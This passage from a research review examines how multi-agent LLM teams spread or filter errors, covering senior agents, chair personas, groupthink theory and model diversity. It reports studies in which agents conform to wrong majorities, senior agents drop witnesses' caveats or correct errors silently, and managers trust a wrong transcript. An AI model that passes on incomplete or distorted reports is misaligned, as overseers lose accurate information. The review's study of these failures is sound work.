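| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 15.2% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.4% | 22.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 28.6% | 11.0% |

Barrak reports repairs as a share of all runs on the exam questions, not as a share of the mistakes that later agents received. Converted to counts, the figures show that planners gave 377 wrong answers in 2,104 runs. Executors corrected 101 of these but changed 11 right answers to wrong ones. Critics then corrected 78 wrong answers and changed 19 right answers to wrong ones. That left 228 wrong answers, about 40% fewer than the planners gave.

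The same critics could lower accuracy on an easier task. They corrected 27% of the wrong answers they received and spoiled 1% of the right ones, so they would break even if 3.7% of the answers were wrong. Gemini planners were wrong on less than 1% of the programming questions. At the same rates, the critics would spoil more of those answers than they corrected.

Barrak credits a structured handoff between agents with gains of up to 36 points over a simple pipeline. The largest gain was on the programming questions, where three Claude agents scored 61.4% with the simple pipeline and 97.6% with the structured handoff. But Claude planners were already right 96.1% of the time before any handoff. In the single-model test, Claude scored only 53.5% on the same questions. Most of the gain must therefore come from something other than the handoff, such as the wording of the prompt or the way the software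 read the answers.

Some repairs may also just come from a stronger model solving the question afresh, which can't be ruled out because no executor answered without seeing the plan. On the exam questions, only the pipeline with Gemini in all three roles beat Gemini working alone, and by only about one point.

### Which agent is to blame?

If the critic misses the planner's mistaken figure of 560, Barrak's method attributes the failure to the planner, because it traces each failure to the first agent whose mistake no agent corrected. This rule partly explains Barrak's conclusion that most failures begin with the planner.

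In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (April 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues instead blame the agent that was acting when failure became inevitable. If the critic was supposed to check the sum, the team could still have recovered until the critic approved the order, so by this rule the critic is to blame.

Experts applied this rule to 220 failed runs from three systems, one of which was a single agent with separate planning and tool-using components. Planners and orchestrators caused 18–29% of the failures, depending on the system. Agents that browsed websites, edited code or otherwise acted on outside systems caused about half. The planners' share leaves out bad plans that a later agent should have caught, so it can't be compared directly with Barrak's figures.

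Early mistakes can be especially hard to trace. An automated investigator given the full record of a run and the correct answer to the task identified the responsible agent 66% of the time but the decisive step only 30% of the time. In Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs a fixed team, the investigator found the decisive step in 8% of cases when the failure came in the first third of the run and 52% when it came in the last third. A poor division of work may cause no visible trouble until much later.

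More supervision wouldn't necessarily prevent most failures. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025, lists 14 kinds of failure, grouped into poor specifications, misalignment between agents and inadequate verification. According to *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, September 2026), MAST's main finding is that most breakdowns come from the first two groups rather than from too little supervision.

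Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) audited 824 annotated logs of messages between agents for errors at handoffs. Of these errors, 36.8% were distorted results that the next agent took as true, 29.1% were missing details, and 27.3% came from ambiguous references, such as two agents using one name for different things. The remaining 6.8% arose because an agent received work it wasn't suited to. A small model that asked clarifying questions at handoffs improved accuracy by up to 4.69%. Asking "does this total include the rubies?" could expose a missing detail, but someone would have to redo the sum to find out that a total of 560 is wrong.

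### Does a senior agent stop errors from spreading?

*From Spark to Fire* (March 2026) tracked how many agents in a team adopted an error planted in the first agent's instructions. In chains of agents, the error spread one agent at a time. In the paper's model, an agent is more likely to adopt an error if several colleagues repeat it. If each colleague alone would persuade it 30% of the time, three together would persuade it 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time. A senior agent that reads every report could stop the error or pass it to the whole team.

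In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues compared team structures with equal computing budgets. They used nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six kinds of task.

| Structure | "Error amplification" | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Agents work separately | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Peers discuss | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Senior agent directs subagents | 4.4 | 46.3% |
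| Senior agent, and subagents also talk | 5.1 | 45.2% |

The first column estimates, from the tokens in the logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that separate agents made 17 times as many mistakes. Separate agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, so separate agents failed 1.18 times as often. After Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, error amplification didn't predict success.

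The separate agents also had no vote. The software joined their reports together, so nothing could remove an error. The three structures that allowed checking solved similar shares of tasks, from 45.2% to 47.7%.

The results behind these averages vary widely by task. In financial analysis, which is easy to divide, teams with a senior agent solved 63% of tasks, compared with 35% for single agents. In a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the last, the teams solved 28%, compared with 57% for single agents. On web research, teams with strong subagents and a weaker senior agent did better than the reverse in all three model families.

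### Does a senior agent weigh objections or count them?

The final answer alone often can't settle this, because an agent that weighs the arguments may reach the same decision as one that counts votes. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, therefore built a benchmark, RI-Bench, that changes what subordinates report and records how the senior agent responds. It has three scenarios based on real institutions:

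- In peer review, an area chair reads a research paper, four reviews and the authors' reply, and recommends whether a conference should accept the paper. A programme chair then decides.
- In court, a judge rules on a US Supreme Court case after one side's argument has misstated a fact about its history. The correct record is in the files.
- In a parliamentary inquiry, a committee chair reports evidence from witnesses, two of whom have each attached two limitations to a claim, such as a small sample.

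In the main peer review test, three vague reviews opposed the conference's historical decision on a paper and one detailed review supported it. Across eight models and 118 papers, the programme chair sided with the vague majority 48% of the time. The rate fell to 28% when the prompts stated the chairs' duties, which included judging the evidence instead of counting votes.

The 48% is hard to interpret without a control, because a model might disagree with the historical decision anyway. Xie and colleagues therefore showed the same models only the paper. They reached the majority's decision 31% of the time, so the reviews account for at most 17 points of the 48%. (The control also left out the authors' reply, which could explain part of the difference.)

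| Model | Same decision from the paper alone | Sided with the majority | Sided with it when told their duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35% | 51% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 36% | 50% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | 25% | 71% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29% | 43% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 42% | 66% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21% | 38% | 29% |
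| All eight | 31% | 48% | 28% |

Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show why the control matters. They had nearly the same rate when given only the paper, but the majority's reviews moved DeepSeek's rate by 17 points and didn't change Opus's overall rate.

These results don't support, as a general rule, the claim in the position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (May 2026) that larger models reach near-total consensus and correct few errors. Opus 5 ranked first of the eight models on an index of general capability and was the least likely to side with the majority, while GLM-5.3 ranked third and was the most likely.

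Stating the duties also made chairs less willing to follow a well-argued majority. When three detailed reviews supported the historical decision and one vague review opposed it, their agreement with the majority fell from 99% to 91%. Part of the improvement in the main test may therefore have come from chairs being less willing to agree with majorities in general.

Details help an objection when both sides have the same number of reviews. With two detailed reviews against two vague ones, chairs took the detailed side more often than they would have from the paper alone, whichever decision it supported. But a majority of vague reviews could outweigh a detailed one. In a smaller test with four models and 30 papers, chairs followed the vague side 28% of the time when two vague reviews opposed one detailed review, 53% when three did and 62% when four did.

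Siding with the majority's vague reviews wasn't necessarily a mistake. Two annotators with machine learning expertise checked the arguments on four of the papers. They found the dissenter's individual points accurate more often than the majority's, but one annotator judged the majority's case better grounded on all four papers, and the other judged it better grounded on three.

The programme chair, the second level of the hierarchy, could read all the original documents, but its decision matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. Even when told to overrule recommendations that merely counted votes, it agreed in 891 of 939 cases. Both chairs ran the same model, so they may have agreed because they judged the evidence alike rather than because the programme chair deferred to the area chair. Either way, an objection that failed to persuade the area chair rarely affected the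 final decision.

### Why do false facts get stopped when caveats get lost?

Judges repeated the planted false fact in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings. The true rate may be even lower, because when human annotators checked 15 of the rulings counted as repeating it, a majority confirmed only 5. The models may have remembered some of these public cases, so the low rate doesn't prove that they checked the record.

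Usually the judge stated the correct fact without mentioning that the lawyer had got it wrong. Judges pointed out the error in 9% of rulings, or 25% when told their duties. In a working team, silent correction would protect the final result, but the subordinate and anyone else using its report wouldn't learn of the mistake.

Committee chairs were much worse at passing on caveats. When they cited a witness's claim, they dropped both of its limitations 47% of the time, or 33% of the time if they had been told their duties. Opus 5 dropped both in 20% of its citations and GLM-5.3-Flash in 65%. These rates are useful mainly for comparing models, because individual annotators' estimates of the loss ranged from 14% to 85% on the same sample of reports.

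A missing caveat is harder to notice than a false fact in the court files, which contradicts another document. A claim without its caveat is shorter and contradicts nothing, so a chair can write a fluent, well-cited report without noticing that anything is missing. The reader then can't tell whether a finding is well established or comes from a small sample.

RI-Bench has no matching teams without a senior agent, so it can't show that hierarchy caused these failures. A single agent summarising the same evidence might lose as many caveats.

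### What happens when a manager sends work back?

Agachan and colleagues compared matching teams whose manager either had or lacked authority over the workers. Five agents wrote a business report on each of 43 gaming laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews. Both versions of the team had the same roles, worker prompts and models, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5. The manager could only comment in the flat version, but in the hierarchical version it could order a worker to revise, up to twice per report.

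A panel of five language models rated the flat teams' reports slightly higher than the hierarchical teams' reports. The flat teams averaged 4.72 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.62, and the difference in clarity was also about 0.1. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens. Two human raters compared 20 pairs of reports, but only one of them usually preferred the flat team's report, so their ratings don't confirm the result.

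Under the manager's authority, writers responded to criticism mainly by qualifying what they had already written rather than rethinking it. Before any revision, the hierarchical teams' drafts used about as many hedging words, such as "may" and "could", as the flat teams' reports. Second drafts had about two more hedges per thousand words, while the typical revision kept 88% of the previous text.

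Agachan and colleagues treat this as a loss of quality, but they didn't measure whether the reports' conclusions were true. Some of the hedges may have been justified, since a writer who has overstated a finding should qualify it.

They also conclude that a manager's authority helps the work when the manager can verify it and harms it when the manager can only offer an opinion. The experiment tested only the claim about opinions. The laptop specifications, the only part of the reports that could be checked, were already almost perfect in both versions, so verification had little to improve. A direct test would give workers a task on which they make checkable mistakes, and let some managers order revisions only after a check had failed.

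### How much depends on the chair's instructions?

A chair can change the outcome without ordering revisions. In *Consistent but Biased* (October 2026), Bai, Zhang and Wang simulated a hospital department of seven agents discussing 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. The chair made the decision in each case. The reports on each patient were identical every time, and only the prompts for the chair and its deputy changed.

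| Chair | Operate now | Surgery planned now or later | All three runs agree | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 100% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 100% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 88% | 90% | 86% |

The personas mainly changed when to operate, not whether to. The chair and deputy ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a smaller test with GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

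A developer who measured reliability by repeating the discussion could mistake a strong bias for sound judgement. The autocratic and avoidant chairs look more reliable by this measure because they gave the same answer more often. But a chair that chose at random to operate in 93.3% of runs, whatever the patient's condition, would make the same decision in all three runs in about 0.933³ + 0.067³ = 81% of cases, only slightly below the autocratic chair's 85%.

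One patient had a compressed spinal cord and signs of excess fluid in the brain, either of which could affect walking. The chair with no persona chose surgery in one run, conservative care in another and more tests in the third. The autocratic chair chose neck surgery in all three runs and never mentioned the fluid. In the published case, the patient's walking kept getting worse after neck surgery, and doctors later treated the fluid too.

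The deputy raised an average of 3.4 objections per run with no persona and 1.0 with the autocratic chair, but in the autocratic runs its prompt told it to soften its disagreement. When the prompts described only the chair's personality, the deputy raised an average of 3.0 objections, and the chair still chose immediate surgery in 77.5% of runs. An agent can therefore keep objecting and have little effect on the decision.

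### When does a hierarchy filter errors, and when does it remove dissent?

Putting one agent in charge has no consistent effect. In Barkett and colleagues' experiment, pairs escalated less often when one agent decided and the other advised than when the two were equals. Anthropic's chief-executive prompt made little difference to teams building a game.

A senior agent is most likely to filter out an error when it can check a report against evidence that its subordinates didn't write, as the judges could, but it has to use that evidence. In *ClawArena-Team* (June 2026), a test of agents managing subagents, some managers trusted a plausible but wrong transcript instead of asking a specialist agent to examine the original image or recording. They also showed entrenchment by carrying old conclusions into later answers after receiving updates.

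Dissent is most likely to disappear when the senior agent sees only a summary, or treats a detailed objection as one vote among several. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (January 2026) points out that a senior agent combining its subagents' work can't detect conflicts it never sees.

Bai and colleagues' simulated hospital included one possible safeguard. Before the chair decided, software gave it a separate list of the neurologist's most important warnings and asked it to answer each one. Even the autocratic chair acted on 76% of the listed warnings, although it left 72% of all warnings unaddressed. The listed warnings were more serious than the rest, so the experiment can't show how much the list itself helped.

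## Is this groupthink?

The word "groupthink" comes from a specific theory about people, and parts of that theory did badly when researchers tested them. Many people would also apply the word to agents, for example when two of them drop their objections and the team agrees on 560, or when an autocratic chair overrides its deputy's warnings.

### What Janis claimed

In *Groupthink*, an early draft of the 1971 article that made the term famous, Janis tries to explain why President Kennedy and his advisers approved the Bay of Pigs invasion. They wrongly believed that a small brigade of Cuban exiles could hold a beachhead against Castro's army and that the United States could keep its role secret.

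The historian Arthur Schlesinger, one of the advisers, had set out strong objections in a memo but said little in the meetings. Kennedy let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt immediately, and when he asked the members one by one for their votes, he skipped Schlesinger. The president's brother took Schlesinger aside and told him not to push his objections further. Secretary of State Dean Rusk didn't tell the group that three officials outside it also strongly opposed the plan.

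Janis's full theory is a causal chain, which Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set out in detail. Certain conditions make members seek agreement, which produces symptoms of groupthink, then defects in decision-making, and finally a greater chance of failure:

- Conditions: The group is cohesive, which Janis considered necessary but not sufficient. It may also be cut off from outside opinion, have a leader who promotes one solution, lack methodical procedures, or consist of people with similar backgrounds and views. Outside threats, recent failures or moral dilemmas put it under stress.
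- Symptoms: Members think the group is invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings, and stereotype their opponents. They put pressure on dissenters, keep quiet about their own doubts, take silence for agreement, and shield the group from unwelcome information.
- Defects: The group surveys too few options and goals, doesn't re-examine its preferred choice or the ones it rejected, and makes no contingency plans. It looks for little information and favours whatever supports its plan.

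Janis argued that members of a cohesive group have less fear of speaking up because they feel accepted. In his account, they adopt the group's wish for unity as their own and stop thinking critically without meaning to. In the popular version of the theory, they keep quiet because they fear punishment. Janis's account is closer to internalisation than to withholding, although Schlesinger himself withheld his doubts.

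According to Aldag (2022), Janis also wrote in *Groupthink* that the term applies only when nearly all the symptoms are present, along with the conditions and the defects.

### How well has the theory held up?

Janis chose his cases knowing how they had ended, which makes it easy to find faults in the decisions that failed. Aldag and Fuller note that the early support for groupthink came almost entirely from such case studies. They also criticise a study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster that counted growing signs of groupthink before the launch as evidence of bad decision-making. Any group moves towards agreement as it approaches a decision, so the same pattern could also precede a good decision.

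In the broadest laboratory test of the theory, *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables*, Park (2000) videotaped discussions in 64 groups of four people and measured all 24 variables in Janis's model. Only two of 23 predictions held. Aldag points out that seven other results were statistically significant in the opposite direction. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about one significant result in 23 tests, so many of the variables do seem to be related, but mostly not in the way Janis thought.

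Park put the groups together for the study, so they had little shared history, whereas Janis was writing about close-knit groups making decisions under severe threat. Janis's theory might still be right about close-knit groups, but if it applies only to them, it is less useful for understanding agent teams, which usually have no shared history either.

Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviews the theory more favourably and shows which parts fared best. Cohesion, the condition Janis thought most important, had little support. A meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. A 1992 analysis of ten historical cases linked the search for agreement to faults in a group's structure and procedures, but only weakly to cohesion or stress.

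Studies fairly consistently supported a link between directive leadership and groupthink. In one 1985 experiment, groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions and accepted the leader's, but their members privately agreed with the chosen solution less than members of other groups agreed with theirs. Esser also cites a reanalysis of Janis's cases, which found that group members publicly agreed with the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions without privately accepting them. So groupthink in people, if it is a single phenomenon at all, seems to include both hiding disagreement and coming to believe the group's view.

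Groupthink may not be a single phenomenon. *The organizational application of groupthink and its limitations in organizations* found that its symptoms formed two separate clusters in teams facing crises. One cluster was associated with better team performance, and the other had no significant relationship to it.

### What does an agent have in place of these causes?

| Condition | Evidence in people | Closest equivalent in an agent team |
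|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Weak | A shared group label, or instructions to value harmony |
| Similar members | Some, from case studies | Copies of one model |
| Stress | Mixed | None established |
| Directive leader | Fairly consistent | A senior agent that promotes one answer |
| Insulation | Some, mostly from case studies | A shared context with no outside sources |

Agents have no friendships to protect, but group labels can still affect them. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that agents conformed more to a wrong consensus when it came from their own group than when it came from another group. This resembles the sense of belonging to a group, a part of cohesion that most laboratory studies of people may have failed to create.

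Janis's main principle was that friendlier groups are in greater danger of groupthink. The evidence from agents is mixed. In Mansuri and colleagues' study, agents withheld more when told to value agreement. In Qian's, friendly and hostile instructions changed how much agreement agents expressed, but nearly all their final answers matched their first.

Similarity among members is a much closer match. Janis worried about advisers with the same background, and copies of a model have the same weights (learned parameters). But shared weights can make agents agree even if they never communicate, so their agreement isn't necessarily a social effect.

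Fear of exclusion is the hardest cause to apply to language model agents, though it belongs more to the popular idea of groupthink than to Janis's theory. In *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025) discuss a related theory that people with minority views keep quiet because they fear isolation. They say this explanation doesn't directly apply to language models, and ask whether text generation alone could produce the same pattern. Training is another possible cause. *POIROT* (2026) cites earlier research showing that models trained on human feedback tend to match the views of whoever they are talking to, so an agent could agree out of trained habit without fearing exclusion.

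Language model agents have no good equivalent of stress. Researchers can tell an agent in a prompt that its job is at risk, as Barkett and colleagues did in some of theirs, but if the agent's behaviour changes, it may only be acting as a stressed person would.

Insulation is easier to reproduce. Agents without search tools can use only what the model learned in training and what is in their prompts. If they all read the same discussion, an early mistake reaches everyone with no outsider to question it, even if the agents have no wish for unity.

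Directive leadership is the best-supported cause of groupthink in people, and it is easy to create with a prompt. Bai and colleagues based their autocratic hospital chair on research about directive leaders. When the prompt described only the chair's personality, the chair still tended to operate immediately, but it no longer ignored warning signs or dropped backup plans. Janis's theory predicts that such faults occur together, but here the rush to a decision appeared without the other two.

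### How do agents compare with people on the same task?

The most direct comparisons use a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the solver must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The correct choice is every card showing a vowel or an odd number, but many people choose the even number instead of the odd one.

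*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, September 2026) recreated 100 online discussions of this puzzle. Each agent stood in for one participant and started with that person's first answer. In the main experiment, the agents ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in either chat or reasoning mode.

Only 24% of the human groups ended in full agreement, but about a fifth of the participants never posted, and one silent person's earlier answer could keep a group from counting as fully agreed. Shao therefore focused on the 45 groups in which everyone spoke. Of these, 51.1% agreed fully, compared with 85.2% of the matching agent groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. The comparison is still imperfect because agents had to state a final answer and people did not have to.

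To see how much of this agreement came from discussion, Shao ran all 100 groups again with and without the other agents' messages:

| | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer | All agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat mode, messages hidden | 26.3% | 4.7% | 31.0% |
| Chat mode, messages visible | 55.0% | 32.0% | 87.0% |
| Reasoning mode, messages hidden | 91.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |
| Reasoning mode, messages visible | 88.3% | 11.7% | 100.0% |

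In chat mode, seeing the other agents' messages produced most of the agreement and increased both right and wrong consensus. In reasoning mode, the agents mostly solved the puzzle on their own. Discussion added little agreement, but it produced some wrong consensus where there had been none.

The reasoning agents' success depended on the familiar form of the puzzle. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 98.7% of their groups still agreed fully, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Shao didn't repeat the hidden-message test on this version, so it's unclear whether the agents misled one another or each made the same mistake separately.

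Agents don't always agree more than people do. In a small test based on a classroom discussion of hiring ethics, the agents stuck to their assigned opinions more firmly than the 20 students stuck to theirs.

Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, used the same collection of human discussions but let agents start with their own answers. Their teams of three ran small open models, either copies of one or a mixture. The agents followed majorities more than people did, settled earlier, and were less likely to bring up a card that only one member had chosen. The results of the discussions were less one-sided:

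| | People | Agents, range across eight kinds of team |
|---|---|---|
| Members who began wrong and ended right | 27.1% | 20.6–54.5% |
| Members who began right and ended wrong | 19.6% | 12.2–78.7% |
| Groups whose average final score was below their best member's first score | 47.8% | 21.7–41.2% |

By the last measure, people did worse than every kind of agent team. They also began with more varied answers, which makes it easier for a group to fall below its best member. A researcher who looked only at results could conclude that people had the bigger groupthink problem, while one who looked at how the groups reached agreement could conclude that the agents did. We can learn little about frontier models from either comparison, because a team of GPT-5 agents scored 98.3% on the puzzle and left few mistakes to study.

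Knop, Hendriks and Sturm (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration*, compared how agents and people behave in discussions, classifying each contribution by its role, such as asking for an opinion or agreeing. When one agent asked the others what they thought, they quickly agreed and skipped the critical discussion typical of human groups. Knop and colleagues say this resembles the way human groups lose accuracy, but they attribute it to how the agents interact rather than to pressure between them. Classifying the messages can't by itself show why criticism was missing.

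*GILCID*, a framework presented at the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 conference, comes closest to measuring groupthink directly. Its five measures cover groupthink as well as pressure to conform, minorities falling silent, and discussion pushing a group towards a more extreme position. It reports "human-like groupthink dynamics" that shift agents' decisions and stated positions, and that depend on the task, the size of the group and the presence of authority. This is evidence of similar behaviour, but to meet Janis's standard, a study would also have to show that his conditions were present and had caused that behaviour.

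Even among people, agreement can grow without those conditions. In 2011, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues studied how a crowd's estimates change when people learn what others have answered. According to Tak and colleagues' summary of the result, social influence can make opinions less varied and people more confident without making them more accurate.

A group can converge on a wrong answer without anyone feeling loyal or afraid. Suppose five people estimate the number of gems in the chest at 400, 450, 500, 550 and 600, when the true total is 595. They see the average, 500, and each moves halfway towards it, giving 450, 475, 500, 525 and 550. The average is still 95 too low, but the range has halved and no longer includes the right answer.

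### Does the label help?

Some predictions from human psychology have held for agents, which supports researchers who describe agents in human terms. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes experiments based on Asch's line test, in which models answered perfectly alone but began to conform when told that a group had chosen the wrong line. They conformed more to groups of "scientists" or "judges" than to groups of "kids" or "chatbots". This fits the psychologist Bibb Latané's theory that conformity depends on a group's size, unanimity and authority. Ko and colleagues also say that the weaknesses they found in agent teams mirror human group biases.

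But these results support theories of conformity that predate groupthink and don't depend on Janis's chain of causes. Aldag makes the same criticism of research on people. If "groupthink" just means too much agreement-seeking, Asch and others had already described it, and if it means whatever came before a bad decision, it doesn't explain the decision.

Whether we call this groupthink matters because the word suggests remedies. Janis recommended that leaders hide their preferences at first, that groups consult outsiders, and that someone play devil's advocate. A developer can easily keep a senior agent from announcing its answer early, and the evidence on directive leaders is a reason to try. But removing pressure to agree won't help if the agents all made the same mistake before they talked.

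Hiding the other agents' answers should reduce agreement if group pressure causes it, but should change little if shared weights do. Shao's chat agents fit the first prediction and the reasoning agents mostly fit the second, so the label "groupthink" would cover two different problems even in the same model.

Another test is to replace every agent with a fresh copy that reads the old discussion. If agreement depends on loyalty built up over time, the copies should object more readily than the agents they replaced, but if it depends on the text they read, they should agree about as readily. De Marzo and colleagues' experiment favours the second explanation, because their groups kept a position even though no agent remembered how the group had reached it.

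*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) goes further and argues that the fault lies in the network of agents, so better individual models would do little to remove it. It cites groups that developed a strong shared bias even though each agent had none on its own. But in Anthropic's hidden profile results, groups running Claude Mythos 5 did far better than groups running other models on the same tasks, which counts against the paper's claim as a general rule.

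## Does it help to keep members different, separate or loosely connected?

Two changes might have prevented the gem team's wrong consensus. A different model might not have made the mistake that A, B and C shared, and D and E might have kept the right total if they had read fewer of the others' answers. But a different model may also be less accurate, and agents that read less of one another's work miss good arguments as well as bad ones.

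### When does a different model improve a team?

A team benefits when its members' errors are weakly correlated. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) distinguishes low error correlation from simply having varied answers, which a team could get by adding a member that guesses.

Suppose a model that is right 90% of the time on two-option questions votes with two weaker models, and all three err independently. The majority is right if the strong model and at least one weaker model are right, or if both weaker models are right when the strong one is wrong:

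| Accuracy of each weaker model | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 60% | 79.2% |
| 70% | 86.8% |
| 75% | 90.0% |
| 80% | 92.8% |

The weaker models lower the team's accuracy if they are right less than 75% of the time. At 75%, each has odds of 3 to 1 of being right, so their combined odds equal the strong model's 9 to 1. If the two share errors, the threshold is higher than 75%.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* tested 80 teams, each made up of three different small models. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7%, teams of three middling ones 87.0% and teams of three weak ones 75.6%. The paper concludes that members' strength matters and variety doesn't. But every team was mixed, so we can't tell from this ranking what variety adds when strength is equal. A direct test would hold the members' average accuracy fixed and vary only how far their errors overlap.

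The paper did hold the number of generated answers fixed when comparing debate with voting. Three models debating for three rounds scored 88.4%, slightly below the 89.4% for a vote over nine separate answers from the same models. The vote did better even though mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model.

Some teams of weak or middling models beat their best member by 10 points or more on knowledge questions. In those cases, voting gained 16.4 points over that member and debate gained 13.5. However, the best member answered only once. Voting over nine answers from a single model raised accuracy on the same kinds of question by 7–8 points on average, so repeated sampling probably accounts for part of the teams' gain.

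Results from other small models are less encouraging. In six of eight comparisons by Bertalanič and Fortuna, a mixed team of two models did worse than a team made up only of copies of the better one. On hard arithmetic, a half-Qwen, half-Llama team scored 33.7% after debate, below both all-Qwen teams (58.8%) and all-Llama teams (39.3%). Yet the mixed Llama and Ministral team scored 62% on the same test, far better than copies of either model. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), mixed teams of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters mostly scored between the worst and best teams of copies. That may still be a reasonable result for a developer who doesn't know in advance which model is best at the task.

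A 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, often cited in favour of mixing models, sent each call at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. The mixture beat the better of the two models in three of four debate methods. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that the study's baseline answered only once and that its results table doesn't report the amount of computation. A mixture may also reduce a shared bias, as Okawa reported, without making the answers more accurate.

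### Are different personas a cheap substitute?

Developers can also give copies of one model different personas. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* wrote 50 unconventional ones, including a Zen master who speaks in koans. For each of 23 models, it then picked the three personas that the model represented most similarly and the three it represented most differently. The table shows how accuracy changed compared with a debate without personas.

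| Test | Three similar personas | Three very different personas |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | −4.3 points | −2.7 points |
| General knowledge | −4.2 points | −1.3 points |
| Commonsense | −7.3 points | −4.4 points |

Varying the personas made them less harmful, but using no personas was better still. Giving the agents different sampling temperatures had almost no effect. The harm from personas was smaller for stronger models, and with the largest, Llama 4 Scout, varied personas beat a vote by 2 and 4 points on two tests of 100 questions each. Personas may therefore work better with frontier models, but results from one model are weak evidence for this.

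### Why write ideas down before talking?

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) summarises the long history of research on separation in human groups. Studies, including a 1991 meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues, found that people come up with more ideas working alone than in groups, contrary to what Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, had claimed. In 1987, Diehl and Stroebe identified a major cause, production blocking, in which people can't develop their own ideas while listening to someone else's. The nominal group technique avoids this by having members write down their ideas separately before they discuss them.

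Agents can avoid production blocking because they can all write at the same time. They can still be drawn towards the first idea they read, which is a reason to collect their answers before showing them anyone else's. Ordinary multi-agent debate already does this in its first round. Collecting answers separately takes little extra effort, but it can't remove a mistake that the agents share from the start.

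### Do teams of agents produce varied ideas?

Chen and colleagues had small teams discuss 20 machine learning topics and write research proposals, with 50 separate sessions per topic for each way of organising the team. Most of the teams ran DeepSeek-V3. The main measure of variety, the Vendi score, estimates how many distinct proposals a set contains. Software converts each proposal to a vector and puts the similarities between all n proposals in a matrix. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of that matrix divided by n, then:

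Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For two proposals with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The Vendi score is 1 if the proposals are identical, about 1.4 if their similarity is 0.8, and 2 if it is zero. Three other measures tracked the distance between pairs of proposals, their distance from the average proposal, and repeated phrases. When five doctoral students judged which of two sets was more varied, the Vendi score matched the majority's choice 87% of the time.

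The study compared five kinds of team. The within-topic scores below for the vertical and no-role teams are based partly on differences the paper reports.

| Team | Vendi score, all topics together | Vendi score within a topic | Quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal: first-year doctoral students | 8.1 | 2.8 | 7.88 |
| Leader-led: a senior expert directs juniors | 6.9 | 2.3 | 8.03 |
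| Vertical: several levels of seniority | 6.1 | 2.5 | 8.32 |
| No assigned roles | 5.6 | 3.1 or 1.7 | 7.95 |
| Interdisciplinary: experts from different fields | 4.6 | 2.2 | 8.50 |

Horizontal teams had the most variety across topics and interdisciplinary teams the least. The order was reversed for quality, though the scores fell in a small range and the judge was DeepSeek-V3 itself.

Chen and colleagues conclude that authority suppresses variety, and their scores for variety within each topic are fair evidence that a leader narrows the search. The paper gives conflicting within-topic figures for teams without roles, one putting them first and the other last. Runs at two other temperatures gave these teams 3.4, which supports the higher figure, and leader-led teams scored 18–26% lower at all three temperatures. When all the topics were scored together, leader-led teams came second, ahead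 of teams without roles, but the within-topic score matters more to a team working on one problem.

Seniority alone doesn't explain the effect. When agents talked as equals, senior personas produced slightly more variety than junior ones (3.0 compared with 2.9). In the leader-led teams, juniors stayed closer to the leader's opening than members of horizontal teams did to their first speaker's. The juniors opened with phrases such as "Building on" in about 61% of sessions and with open disagreement in fewer than 1%. But they wrote only about 340 words per session, compared with 1,200 in the horizontal teams, so they had less room to develop ideas of their own.

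Larger teams added little variety. Increasing the team from three agents to seven raised the average within-topic score from 3.09 to 3.32. Chen and colleagues also divide the score by the number of agents and report a fall from 1.03 to 0.47. That ratio is hard to interpret, because each session produced a single proposal however many agents took part.

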